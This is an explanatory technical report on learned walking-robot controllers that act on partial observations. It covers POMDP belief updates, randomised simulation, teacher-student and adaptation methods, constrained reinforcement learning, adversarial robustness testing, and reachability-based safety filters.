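# Learned controllers in partly observed environments and the gap to formal safety guarantees

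## What is a learned reflex, and what can it fail to see?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers long wrote the controllers of walking robots by hand, from equations of motion and a growing list of special cases. Many now train them instead, using a program that adjusts a neural network in simulation until the robot scores well at its task. These controllers cope with conditions that nobody programmed them for, but they rarely come with a proof that they will keep the machine out of danger. Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, supplies such proofs, but in its standard form it requires a controller that has access to the machine's true state and a designer who knows the equations of motion to within a bounded error. A learned controller whose sensors measure only part of what matters does not meet these requirements.

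Cameras register only the surface of the ground, so a foothold that looks safe may still collapse under load, as Medeiros, Dessy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Load-bearing Assessment for Safe Locomotion of Quadruped Robots on Collapsing Terrain*. Their robot tests each planned foothold before stepping on it. It balances on three legs and presses with the fourth, applying each force it expects to exert there for a tenth of a second. A robot that must move quickly cannot test every foothold this way, and it has little time to react when one gives way. *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion* (2020) puts the window for preventing a fall at roughly 0.2 to 0.5 seconds.

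The alternative is to react. In *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling*, Kadokawa, Matsunaga and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a four-legged robot with wheels for feet. Fifty times a second, the network receives 57 numbers (the body's turning rate, the direction of gravity, joint positions and speeds, the current driving command, and its own last output) and returns 16 joint commands. It has no camera or map. In the simulated test, a patch of floor stops carrying weight between 0.05 and 0.20 seconds after a wheel touches it, which leaves time for at most ten decisions. The robot stayed up for the next three seconds in over 90% of trials at every speed tested. A controller trained only on firm ground, paired with a detector that triggered its retreat, stayed up in under 20%. The firm-ground controller could not keep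 its balance while its support disappeared. Late triggering does not explain the difference, because the detector could only make the retreat start earlier.

"Reflex" here means a fast learned reaction computed directly from recent observations, with no planning at run time. Hand-written controllers have reflexes too, but an engineer has to specify each one and its trigger. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) describes a reflex that nobody specified. When the robot caught a front foot on a step, it swung the foot higher on the next attempt, up to 22.5 cm compared with 12.9 cm in ordinary walking. It also reacted when an obstacle hit it mid-shin, which a script that waits for foot contact would have missed.

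### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the method used to train both robots, the state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next. An action is what the controller does at one step, and the reward is a number that scores the result. The policy is the controller's rule for choosing an action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ], where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

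Walking robots are usually trained in simulation, with friction, masses and other conditions varied at random. In *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) describe the result as thousands of hours of simulated experience distilled into a network of under 10 million parameters, small enough for a control loop that runs 50 to 200 times a second.

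A reward function penalizes failure without forbidding it. In Kadokawa and colleagues' scheme, a completed retreat earns between 20 and 40 points, with more for harder terrain. A fall loses 4 points and ends the run, so the robot also forfeits whatever it could still have earned. A policy that falls occasionally can score very well under such a scheme, and training does not favor removing the last few falls if doing so would lose more points elsewhere.

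### Acting without seeing the state

The simplest mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that the policy sees the state. The collapse robot plainly does not: whether the next patch of floor will hold is part of the state, and before contact the joint readings are the same either way. The standard model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six parts:

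- S, the set of possible states, and A, the set of actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s
- Ω, the set of possible observations
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′

A policy that responds only to its latest observation must act the same way in all places that look alike, so it needs some memory of what came before. In a POMDP the belief b does that work. It assigns each state a probability, given every action and observation so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

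b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum moves probability along the possible transitions, the factor O weights each resulting state by how well it fits the observation, and the denominator rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues work this through for a corridor of four cells with a goal in the third. The other three cells look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Suppose the agent starts in one of the three blank cells, each equally likely, goes east and does not see the goal. The probabilities for cells one, two and four become 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After another move east and another blank, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The probability that the agent is east of the goal has risen from one third at the start to nearly three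 quarters, so the favoured direction has changed from east to west. The agent's observation has been the same throughout, so it needs its history to choose the direction.

Sometimes the best action only gathers information. In another of their examples, a person faces two doors, one hiding a tiger (a penalty of 100) and the other a prize worth 10. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. The optimal long-run policy is to listen until one door has been identified as the tiger's two more times than the other, then open the other door. The chance of meeting the tiger is then still about 3%. The policy is to open the door anyway because the expected gain is positive, and maximising expected reward will keep leading to such risks.

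The belief contains everything in the history that is useful for choosing an action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, calls computing it exactly, along with the best policy for it, "wildly intractable". Practical systems therefore replace the belief with a vector that the network learns to use as a summary of the past, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The resulting reflex takes little computation to run, but an engineer cannot simply read off the probability that the ground is about to fail, because training keeps whatever information helped to earn reward and does not necessarily store it as probabilities.

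A summary also cannot recover what the sensors never picked up. Lee and colleagues say that their robot, which has no cameras in its control loop, will walk off a cliff if commanded to. The collapse robot has a milder version of this problem. Driving down a harmless step produces joint readings much like those of a collapse, and on descending steps the robot backed away from solid ground more often than it fell. The rate of these false retreats was at most 10% on any terrain, but training had already included such steps, so more practice on them may not help much.

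### What the model leaves out

The word "uncertainty" covers several different situations, and a method that deals with one of them may be useless in another.

The mildest case is a known quantity that is not measured. For example, a designer knows that there may be an obstacle behind a corner, and the model can represent it, but the sensors cannot detect it. Belief states are designed for such cases, and if the model is correct, the controller can use them to weigh the possibilities, slow down, or move to where it can see.

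A known parameter may also have an unknown value, as with the friction of a floor. Control theory has two established responses, which *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) compares. Adaptive control adjusts the controller as data come in, and requires knowing how the parameter enters the equations. Robust control uses one controller, fixed in advance, that works for every disturbance within a stated bound. Handling either kind of uncertainty about the model together with hidden states is harder than handling each alone. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) still listed finding rigorous and tractable methods for the combination as an open challenge.

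A learned controller can also miss a factor that its designer never put in the model. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) points out that the traditional framework assumes a decision maker who knows all the states and actions. In an example from *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019), an agent prescribes a drug, and a senior pharmacologist objects because the patient has a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful. No amount of data about the factors the agent already considers would have revealed this problem, because the usual learning methods only refine probabilities over a fixed set of hypotheses. Similarly, the belief update above can shift probability among the states in S, but it can't assign any to a state missing from S. If an observation is impossible under every state in S, the denominator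 is zero and the update is undefined.

Methods for handling unmeasured quantities and unknown parameters do not automatically handle factors missing from the model. Whether something is an unknown parameter or a missing factor depends on the model. Friction, for example, is an unknown parameter if the designer included it in the equations, but a missing factor if the designer forgot it. Innes and Lascarides prove that their agent, which can add factors to its model, approaches near-optimal behaviour, but they assume it can consult an expert who knows the true problem and never makes mistakes.

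Learned reflexes have a mixed record in conditions they were not trained on. Lee and colleagues trained a controller only on rigid simulated ground, yet their robot crossed mud, snow, rubble and running water. It also climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm while carrying a 10 kg load that the simulator had never included. Kadokawa and colleagues normally trained their policy on sudden loss of support, gradual sinking and sideways slip. When they left out sudden loss, the median success rate under it dropped below 10%, even though the policy still handled sinking and slipping about as well as before, and both of those also end in loss of support. Neither team could tell from its training procedure which outcome to expect, and this is a bigger problem for a safety argument than the failures themselves.

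### What "safe" can promise

Claims of safety differ as much as kinds of ignorance do. Brunke and colleagues sort them into levels, which come down to three promises.

The weakest safety guarantee is that failures will be few on average. A designer assigns a penalty for breaking a safety rule, then either keeps the expected total penalty below a threshold or merely subtracts the penalty from the reward. A policy that wrecks a robot in one of every hundred runs satisfies an average limit of 0.01 wrecks per run.

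A stronger guarantee bounds the probability of failure. A bound on the whole run is much stronger than the same bound on each step. For example, if a controller makes 50 decisions a second and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being safe, it has only about a 5% chance of getting through a full minute without failure.

The strongest guarantee is that no failure will occur, provided the designer's assumptions about the system, the disturbances and the sensors hold. Brunke and colleagues assume throughout their review that the controller can measure the robot's state, perhaps with noise, and they set aside the problem of estimating it. This assumption is common in the field, but it excludes the collapse robot.

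The 90% figure for that robot is a measurement. With enough trials, it can support a claim about averages or probabilities for collapses like those in the test, but no number of trials can establish the strongest guarantee.

The usual way to get a safety guarantee for a learned policy is to add a safety filter, which checks each action the policy proposes and corrects or replaces it if it could lead to a state with no safe way out. The proof then has to cover only the filter and its fallback policy, not the internals of the neural network.

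A filter is still limited by the model or rating it uses to judge an action. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built a filter for POMDPs that keeps an agent out of forbidden states even while it is learning. The filter's model does not need the right transition probabilities, but it must contain every transition that can really happen, and a missing factor violates that requirement. *Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025) replaces such a model with a second network that rates the risk of each small movement. When the rating passes a threshold, the system interrupts the movement and hands over to a recovery policy. (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani call the interruption a reflex, which is a different use of the word from the one in this report.) The method reduced safety violations in their tests, but the rating is learned,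 so it can be wrong about situations that the training data did not cover.

In a 2026 survey of legged robots, Frey and colleagues write that verifying and certifying the safety of control policies "remains an open problem". They see a substantial gap between what the robots can do and what anyone can prove about them, and note that partial observability makes it difficult even to define which states are safe. No general method can yet guarantee the safety of a learned policy that observes only part of its situation, as reachability analysis can for a controller with full information.

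## How do learned policies cope with conditions they cannot observe?

A walking robot has no sensor for friction, but on a slippery floor its feet slide further than expected from its motor commands. Many hidden conditions similarly affect later measurements. Training can teach a policy to use those measurements, or to act in a way that works tolerably under every condition it is likely to meet. Most current robots combine the two approaches.

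### Memory and randomised simulation

The simplest memory is a stack: the policy receives its last few observations along with the newest one. A stack loses everything older than its length. A recurrent network instead carries a vector of numbers h from step to step and updates it with each observation o:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Training shapes the function f and so determines what the vector retains. *SSR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a stack with a recurrent network in a humanoid robot that walks with one forward-facing camera.

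Giving a controller memory does not ensure that it stores the information it needs. *DAMP* (2026) reports that a recurrent network alone extracted too little information from a humanoid's body sensors, and the robot was often unstable on difficult terrain. Yu and colleagues also train their network to use its memory to reconstruct the height of the ground around the feet and body and to predict the next sensor readings. The simulator provides the correct values, so training can correct the memory directly instead of relying on falls to reveal missing information.

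Memory is useful only if conditions vary during training. In randomised simulation, the designer draws a new set of conditions e (friction, payload, motor strength and so on) from a distribution p(e) and trains the policy to do well on average over the draws:

maximise over π: E over e ~ p(e) of [ E(Σₜ γᵗrₜ | π, e) ]

A legged robot's policy that has no memory must use the same reactions for every condition it cannot observe, such as how slippery the ground is, so it tends to be overcautious on good ground. With memory, the policy can change its gait after the first slip.

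How well a policy copes with conditions it cannot observe depends on what the designer thought to vary in training. *Bridge the Gap* (2025) tested four-legged robots on an oscillating bridge, and policies trained only on rigid ground did significantly worse than those trained on moving ground. One newer approach avoids listing parameters to vary. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a neural network with random weights applies torques to the simulated robot's joints based on the robot's state. Each training run draws new weights. The simulated robot therefore meets errors that no single friction or mass value would produce, although every error is still a torque at a joint.

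### Teachers with hidden information

Teacher-student training uses information that is available in a simulator but hidden from a real robot, such as the exact shape of the ground and the robot's true speed. The designer first trains a teacher policy that receives this information. A student policy, the only one that will run on the real robot, then walks in the simulator, receiving only what the robot's sensors would supply. At every state the student reaches, training reduces the squared difference between its action and the one the teacher would have chosen. The student has to do the walking itself because its mistakes lead to states that the teacher would never visit.

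Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, found two weaknesses in this method. First, matching the teacher moment by moment ignores where an action leads. They therefore also subtract a penalty from the reward when student and teacher disagree at the next state, so that reinforcement learning discourages actions that lead to states where the student cannot follow the teacher. Second, the student has to estimate the height of the ground, which is hidden from it, and earlier estimators blurred the edges of steps and stones. On the hardest simulated terrain, their new estimator had an average height error of 2.3 cm, compared with 7.6 cm and 9.3 cm for two earlier designs. The robot crossed simulated stepping stones 96% of the time with the new estimator, compared with 3% and 0% with the earlier ones.

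A teacher that already has the hidden quantity gains nothing by looking for it, so a student that only copies the teacher sees no examples of looking. Better estimation does not remove this limit. In the problem of the tiger behind one of two doors, a teacher with access to the tiger's position would open the correct door at once and never accept the penalty for listening first. Adding reward-based training can in principle fill the gap, but it does not reliably improve results. *RPL* (Zhang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) added it when combining specialist teachers for slopes, stairs and stepping stones into one student. The student reached lower difficulty on every terrain than with copying alone, because the reward signals for different terrains conflicted.

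A designer can also train a policy without a teacher. Yu and colleagues give the hidden quantities only to the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training and is not deployed on the robot. World models can use hidden quantities during training in much the same way.

### Inferring the terrain from half a second of motion

Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*) infers hidden conditions in a separate step. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) built it for a 12 kg four-legged robot without a camera and trained it in two phases.

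In the first phase, the simulator supplies 17 hidden numbers e: the payload's mass and position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the local ground height. An encoder network μ compresses them into a code z of eight numbers, and the policy π chooses joint positions from the robot's state x, its previous action and the code:

zₜ = μ(eₜ)
aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, zₜ)

Reinforcement learning trains the encoder μ and the policy π together, so the code comes to encode the properties of the terrain and the robot's body that should affect how the robot walks.

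The real robot has no access to e. In the second phase, an adaptation module φ therefore learns to produce the same code from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

ẑₜ = φ(xₜ₋₅₀, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₅₀, …, aₜ₋₁)

φ can estimate the code because the joints do not move exactly as commanded, and the discrepancy depends on the load, the motors and the ground. Training minimises the squared difference between φ's estimate, ẑ, and the true code. Throughout training, the robot walks using φ's estimates, even poor ones, so that φ also learns from stumbles. On the real robot, φ updates the estimate ten times a second, and the policy π uses the latest estimate to choose actions a hundred times a second.

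Kumar and colleagues measured a 73.5% success rate for the policy that used a half-second of motion, in simulations where conditions went slightly beyond the training range and changed during the run. A policy trained by randomisation alone reached 62.4%, and one given the true code reached 76.2%, so the half-second of motion provided most of the benefit of knowing the code. Estimating the 17 hidden numbers directly gave only 56.5%. Different combinations of load and friction can produce the same motion, and the robot only needs to learn how to respond, which is easier than learning to identify the combination.

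The real robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing. It succeeded in 70% of trials going down steps on a hiking trail, though its training included no stairs. With plastic on its feet, it succeeded in 90% of runs across an oiled plastic sheet. In one of these runs, components of the code shifted after the first slip and stayed shifted while the robot regained a regular gait. Failures tended to come from sudden drops on stairs and from rocks that blocked several legs at once.

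The oil run also shows why the method cannot anticipate changes in the ground, since the code changes only after the ground has affected the motion. In the collapse tests of Kadokawa and colleagues, the floor gave way within 0.2 seconds of contact, enough time for about two updates of the code. The policy could still react through its ordinary inputs, but its description of the ground would already be out of date.

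The code also holds much less information than a belief. Training on squared error pushes φ toward the average of the codes that fit the recent motion. If that motion is equally consistent with firm and weak ground, the output that minimizes the expected error is halfway between the codes for the two, and its eight numbers don't indicate the uncertainty. A belief would represent firm and weak ground as separate possibilities, which a controller needs if one of them is dangerous.

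### Why full sensing does not remove the problem

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that better sensors could not remove the need to cope with unobserved conditions, because a policy trained on finitely many environments faces a partly observed problem in any new one, even when its observations contain the whole state.

One example is a robot zookeeper that must find the otters. Every zoo has a map that shows the otter enclosure, so nothing is hidden. The robot can read the map or peek through the windows of each enclosure, and peeking works 95% of the time. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches it to use the map. In new zoos, it will misread some maps. If it misreads more than 5% of them, peeking would have been better, even though it was the worse choice in every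 training zoo.

The formal version starts from the training data D and a probability distribution over the environments M that are consistent with it, P(M | D). The policy does not know which of these it is in. Ghosh and colleagues therefore define a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (M, s) and whose observation is s alone. They prove that a policy's expected reward in the real environment equals its expected reward in this POMDP:

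J(π) = E over M ~ P(M | D) of [ J_M(π) ]

As in other POMDPs, the best policy generally needs memory, because what happens during a run is evidence about M. It may also take actions, such as listening for the tiger, that are not optimal in any single candidate environment.

A guessing game shows how an agent can fail when it ignores what it cannot observe. The agent must name the garment in a picture, loses a point for each wrong answer and keeps guessing until it is right. Suppose a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.64 and a coat with probability 0.36. An agent with memory says "shirt" and then, if necessary, "coat", for an average of 0.36 wrong answers. Without memory, the best strategy is to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.64 and 0.36, which gives an average of 0.96 wrong answers. Standard reinforcement learning produces neither strategy.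 In the experiment, when the trained agent's first answer was wrong, it repeated that answer indefinitely, because in training its first answer had always been right.

Ghosh and colleagues also trained linked groups of policies on overlapping subsets of the training levels of four video games. The combined policy scored higher than a standard method on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. These results are good evidence for the diagnosis, but the theorem assumes that the starting distribution allowed for the real environment, so it does not cover factors missing from every candidate environment. Simulated terrain has the same limit, because even endless variations cover only the conditions the designer thought of.

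### Keeping expected cost below a limit

None of these methods treats a fall as anything other than lost reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a separate cost c for unsafe events and a limit χ on its expected total:

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗcₜ] ≤ χ

A common way to train such a policy is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward. The weight λ is raised while the measured cost is above the limit and lowered while it is below, so the designer does not have to guess in advance how many points to deduct for a fall.

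A constraint on average cost can still permit rare, severe damage. Suppose a designer limits repair costs to an average of €10 per run, without discounting. One controller scuffs the robot's feet on every run, causing €11 of damage each time. Another does no damage in 999 runs out of 1,000 but destroys a €9,000 robot in the other one, for an average of €9. The constraint rejects the first controller and accepts the second. Lowering the limit to €8 would exclude both, but it would still admit a controller that destroys the robot once in 1,200 runs. Testing would probably not expose the problem either, since 20 runs of the accepted controller have a 98% chance of showing no damage.

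Discounting makes this worse. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and a controller that takes 50 steps a second, a crash ten seconds away counts for less than 1% as much as a crash now.

Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani set up the safety problem for Bresa in these terms, but the method acts on individual movements instead of enforcing an average. Its task policy makes slow decisions, such as moving the tip of a robot arm three centimetres in some direction. A faster loop divides each decision into small movements. The safety critic, the network that rates risk, runs in this faster loop, so it can cut a decision short. The baseline used the same components but rated each decision only once, before carrying it out, so it could not respond when noise pushed the robot off course.

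In a simulated navigation task, Bresa could make about 15 checks during a full-length move. Over 120 training episodes, it averaged 61.75 successes and 1.08 collisions, compared with 12.50 and 2.08 for the baseline. In a harder test, a simulated arm had to get through a maze by touch while keeping contact force under 30 newtons. Over 500 training episodes, Bresa averaged 81.6 successes and 165.6 violations, compared with 10.5 and 271.1 for the baseline. Checking more often clearly helped, but a third of the training episodes still ended in a violation. The best of 12 trained policies succeeded in 196 of 200 simulated tests, with two violations. After longer training, it completed all ten runs on a real arm, including runs with added obstacles and pushes from a stick.

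In the navigation task, the critic is short-sighted because it multiplies future risk by 0.65 for each step ahead and intervenes only when the score exceeds 0.30. Under the usual definition of such a score, a collision that is certain to happen in three steps scores about 0.65³ = 0.27, so the critic allows the movement. Whether the robot can still escape safely at that point depends on its speed and surroundings, but the threshold does not vary with either.

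### Evidence from legged and humanoid robots

Learned walking has improved a lot since Rapid Motor Adaptation. The policy in *PointWalker* (2026) used laser scanners and no map to walk a four-legged robot with a 25 kg load along a 2.5 km mountain route, climbing 200 m in about 46 minutes. Humanoids, which fall more easily, now manage comparable distances. Sun and colleagues report a continuous 1.5 km outdoor walk over stairs, slopes and grass without a reset or physical help, and Yu and colleagues report a 1.3 km walk through an industrial park in 40 minutes without a misstep. In the 1.5 km walk, a person set the direction and speed by joystick, so the policy kept the robot upright but did not decide where it was safe to go.

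Repeated trials show reliability better than a single long walk. Sun and colleagues' robot succeeded in 69 of 70 trials over seven kinds of terrain, failing once, on stepping stones. In 20 trials per terrain, Yu and colleagues' robot climbed and descended stairs every time, crossed an 80 cm gap 19 times, and crossed a 90 cm gap, wider than any in training, 17 times. *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026) reports 37 successes in 40 trials on stones, stairs, gaps and beams, but rough outdoor terrain remains untested.

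Success rates can change abruptly with small changes in conditions. The robot in *RAIWAY* (2026), which has two wheeled legs and no camera, completed 11 consecutive round trips on stairs with 14 cm steps but succeeded in only 3 of 10 trials on 15 cm steps. Averages can also hide poor performance in particular conditions. In *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (2026), a simulated humanoid completed 94.0% of 1,650 trials on uneven terrain, but only 30% of those in which it ran over a pyramid of 15 cm steps. Moving the same policy to another simulator lowered the overall figure by 4.9 percentage points.

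A policy that succeeds in simulation can still fail on a real robot. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) compared policies trained with and without a penalty for stepping near edges. Both climbed simulated stairs every time, but on real stairs one succeeded in 10 of 10 trials and the other in 8. The gap between simulation and reality was wider for a humanoid built by Zhang, Seo and colleagues, which finished a simulated course in 10 of 10 trials in each direction but a similar real course in only 6 of 10. Three of the four failures happened because the robot's feet landed too near an edge. In the fourth, a 2 kg load swung on its hook and pulled the robot off balance. The simulator did not include swinging loads, since training applied only vertical forces to the robot's hands.

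### Searching for a fall

Trials like these sample the conditions that the experimenters set up, while an adversarial test searches for the worst conditions within stated limits. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a second network as the adversary. It receives the robot's observations, chooses disturbances and earns reward by making the robot fall. Bounds on the size of each disturbance and on how fast it can change keep the attack realistic.

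The first experiment tested a simple simulated policy against sideways pushes of up to 100 newtons along each axis. Four standard push tests, with constant, repeated or sudden forces, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. An adversary working within the same force limit made the robot fall every time. Of 100 volunteers with a robotics background, each given a joystick and five minutes, only three knocked the robot over. A policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons withstood larger attacks than one trained without them, but an adversary with the same limit still made it fall.

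The more informative test attacked a policy with recurrent memory that the winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots exploring underground. The adversary could topple the robot on flat ground by altering its tilt reading by up to 3° and issuing ordinary driving commands of up to 0.5 metres per second. The attack worked in simulation and in reality (the experimenters stopped the real robot just before it hit the floor), but failed when tilt errors were limited to at most 2°. Errors of nearly 3° are realistic, since the robot's own tilt estimate was sometimes wrong by almost that much on flat indoor ground.

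Shi and colleagues found that no single type of disturbance could make this policy fail within the limits they set, but any two together could. Their attack shows that a harmful combination exists within the normal range of sensor errors and driving commands. It does not show how often a working robot would meet one, because the attack coordinates the errors with the commands in a way that ordinary use would not.

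Finding such attacks is useful because the policy can train on them. After Shi and colleagues replaced 5% of the randomised disturbances with adversarial ones, a new adversary could not topple the robot even with tilt errors of up to 5°, and the robot followed commands about as well as before. In simulation, the attacks in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) brought down two four-legged robots within about two seconds, and retraining gradually restored their performance. The gain can be modest. Under a constant external force, the two-legged robot in *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) fell after 9.71 seconds on average with adversarial training and after 8.48 seconds without it. A contest between controller and adversary can also be used to learn a safe set.

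### What a passed test establishes

Field trials estimate how often a policy fails under the conditions of the trials, but the estimate is imprecise when there are few trials. If a robot succeeds 20 times out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent runs under the same conditions without a failure, and a 1.5 km walk counts as one run.

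More trials would not settle the matter, because a measured failure rate applies only to the way the test conditions were chosen. A thousand random pushes without a fall support a failure rate below about 0.3% for random pushes. That is consistent with the adversary making the same policy fall every time, because random pushes almost never arrive in the order that causes a fall.

A fall caused by an adversary proves that the policy is not safe against every disturbance within the stated limits, but a search that finds no fall is much weaker evidence that the policy is safe. When Shi and colleagues rewarded an adversary for lowering the walking policy's reward, it made the robot walk badly but never made it fall. An adversary with a better-designed reward did make it fall, so anyone who had tried only the first would have overestimated the policy's safety. In another experiment, they retrained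 a policy against pushes from one side, and the next adversary succeeded by pushing from the other.

Testing cannot cover every sequence of disturbances a walking robot might face. Even if a disturbance could take only two values at each control step, five seconds of walking at 50 control steps a second would allow 2²⁵⁰ different sequences. A guarantee has to cover all of them by calculation, which requires a model of how the robot moves and a bound on what can disturb it.

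## What does reachability analysis guarantee, and what must be known first?

A car is travelling at 10 m/s toward an obstacle. If full braking slows it by 5 m/s every second, it stops in 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m. On a slippery road, full braking may slow it by only 3 m/s every second, and it then needs 16.7 m. If the road is that slippery and the car is 15 m from the obstacle, it has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time.

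Reachability analysis works backwards from the failure set, one step at a time, to find in advance every state from which some allowed disturbance leads to failure whatever the controller does. The calculation needs only the worst disturbance at each step, so it covers every sequence of disturbances without listing them.

### The safety value

The designer first defines a failure function g, which is positive for states outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. A common choice is the distance to the failure set. The car's state x is its distance p from the obstacle and its speed v, and its failure function is g(x) = p.

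The designer also needs a model of the motion, ẋ = f(x, u, d). Here ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, u is the control, and d is the disturbance, which can be anything within a stated bound. For the car, u runs from 0 (coasting) to 1 (full braking), and d is the deceleration that full braking produces, somewhere between 3 and 5 m/s²:

ṗ = −v
v̇ = −u·d

The safety value is the smallest margin along the future under the best control and the worst disturbance:

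V(x) = max over u, min over d of [ smallest g(x(t)) at any later time t ]

If V(x) is positive, some control keeps the system out of the failure set. The states where V is zero or negative are doomed, and papers usually call the set of them the backward reachable tube. For the car, the best control is full braking, the worst disturbance is 3 m/s², and the gap is smallest where the car stops, so:

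V(p, v) = p − v²/6

At 10 m/s, the value is 3.3 m when the car is 20 m from the obstacle and −1.7 m when it is 15 m away. A driver who brakes at 15 m will still stop in time on a dry road, so calling that state "doomed" means only that no control can guarantee safety.

The maximum and minimum describe a game between the controller and an opponent who sets the disturbance. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard version, in which the opponent can react to the controller's current action but cannot foresee its future actions. Real roads do not react to drivers, so this assumption is cautious.

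When time advances in steps, the value satisfies an equation that a computer can solve:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u, min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

In this version, f gives the next state instead of a rate of change. The value of a state is the smaller of its present margin and the best value the controller can guarantee one step later. Suppose the car is 20 m away at 10 m/s and each step lasts one second. Coasting leaves it 10 m away at the same speed, where the value is −6.7. Full braking on the worst road leaves it 11.5 m away at 7 m/s, where the value is 11.5 − 49/6 = 3.3. Braking therefore gives the maximum, and V = min{20, 3.3} = 3.3, which matches the result from the formula.

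To solve the equation without a formula, the computer starts with V = g and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state. Each round extends the guarantee by one step, and for many systems the values eventually stop changing.

The continuous version is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, here in the form used by Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*:

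min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), g(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = g(x)

H(x, ∇V) = max over u, min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

T is the end of the period under study, and ∂V/∂t is how fast the value of a fixed state changes with the time t. The gradient ∇V gives how fast the value changes with each state variable, so ∇V · f is how fast the value changes as the system moves. The Hamiltonian H is the best such rate the controller can guarantee. The term g(x) − V(x, t) keeps the value from exceeding the present margin.

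If the values converge as the period grows longer, the ∂V/∂t term disappears, and the car's formula satisfies the equation that remains. Its gradient is (1, −v/3), so ∇V · f = −v + v·u·d/3. Under the worst disturbance, d = 3, this equals −v(1 − u), and full braking, u = 1, raises it to zero. The other term, g − V = v²/6, is never negative, so the smaller of the two is zero, as the equation requires.

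### When the filter overrides the driver

The table below shows the car's safe set. "Safe" marks states where the car can stop even if it brakes at only 3 m/s², "dry only" marks states where it can stop at 5 m/s² but not at 3, and "too late" marks states where it cannot stop at either rate.

| Distance | 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 15 m/s | 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | safe | safe | safe | safe |
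| 45 m | safe | safe | safe | dry only |
| 25 m | safe | safe | dry only | too late |
| 15 m | safe | dry only | too late | too late |
| 3 m | dry only | too late | too late | too late |

The exact boundary is the curve p = v²/6. A designer who cannot rule out the slippery road has to count the "dry only" states as doomed.

A switching filter uses the value to decide who controls the car:

- If V stays positive after the driver's action under every allowed disturbance, the filter lets the action through.
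- Otherwise it applies the fallback policy, which is the action with the best guaranteed value. Here that is full braking.

At 10 m/s, a filter that checks 50 times a second first overrides a coasting driver about 16.9 m from the obstacle. That includes the 0.2 m the car covers between checks. With one check a second, the filter would have to override the driver at 26.7 m.

The discrete equation explains why this keeps the car safe indefinitely. V(x) can never exceed the best value that the controller can guarantee one step later, so from a safe state the fallback leads to another state at least as safe, whatever the allowed disturbance does. The driver's action goes through only if it also leads to a safe state. The next state is therefore safe either way, and the same reasoning applies there. This holds even if the driver tries to crash, as long as the car started in the safe set. The values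 must have converged, however, because a value computed for the next five seconds guarantees safety only for those five seconds.

In continuous time, the argument relies on Nagumo's 1942 theorem that a system stays in a set if, everywhere on the boundary, its motion points inward or along it. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, uses this theorem to show that switching to the fallback at the boundary is enough to keep the system in the set, because the value does not decrease there under the fallback.

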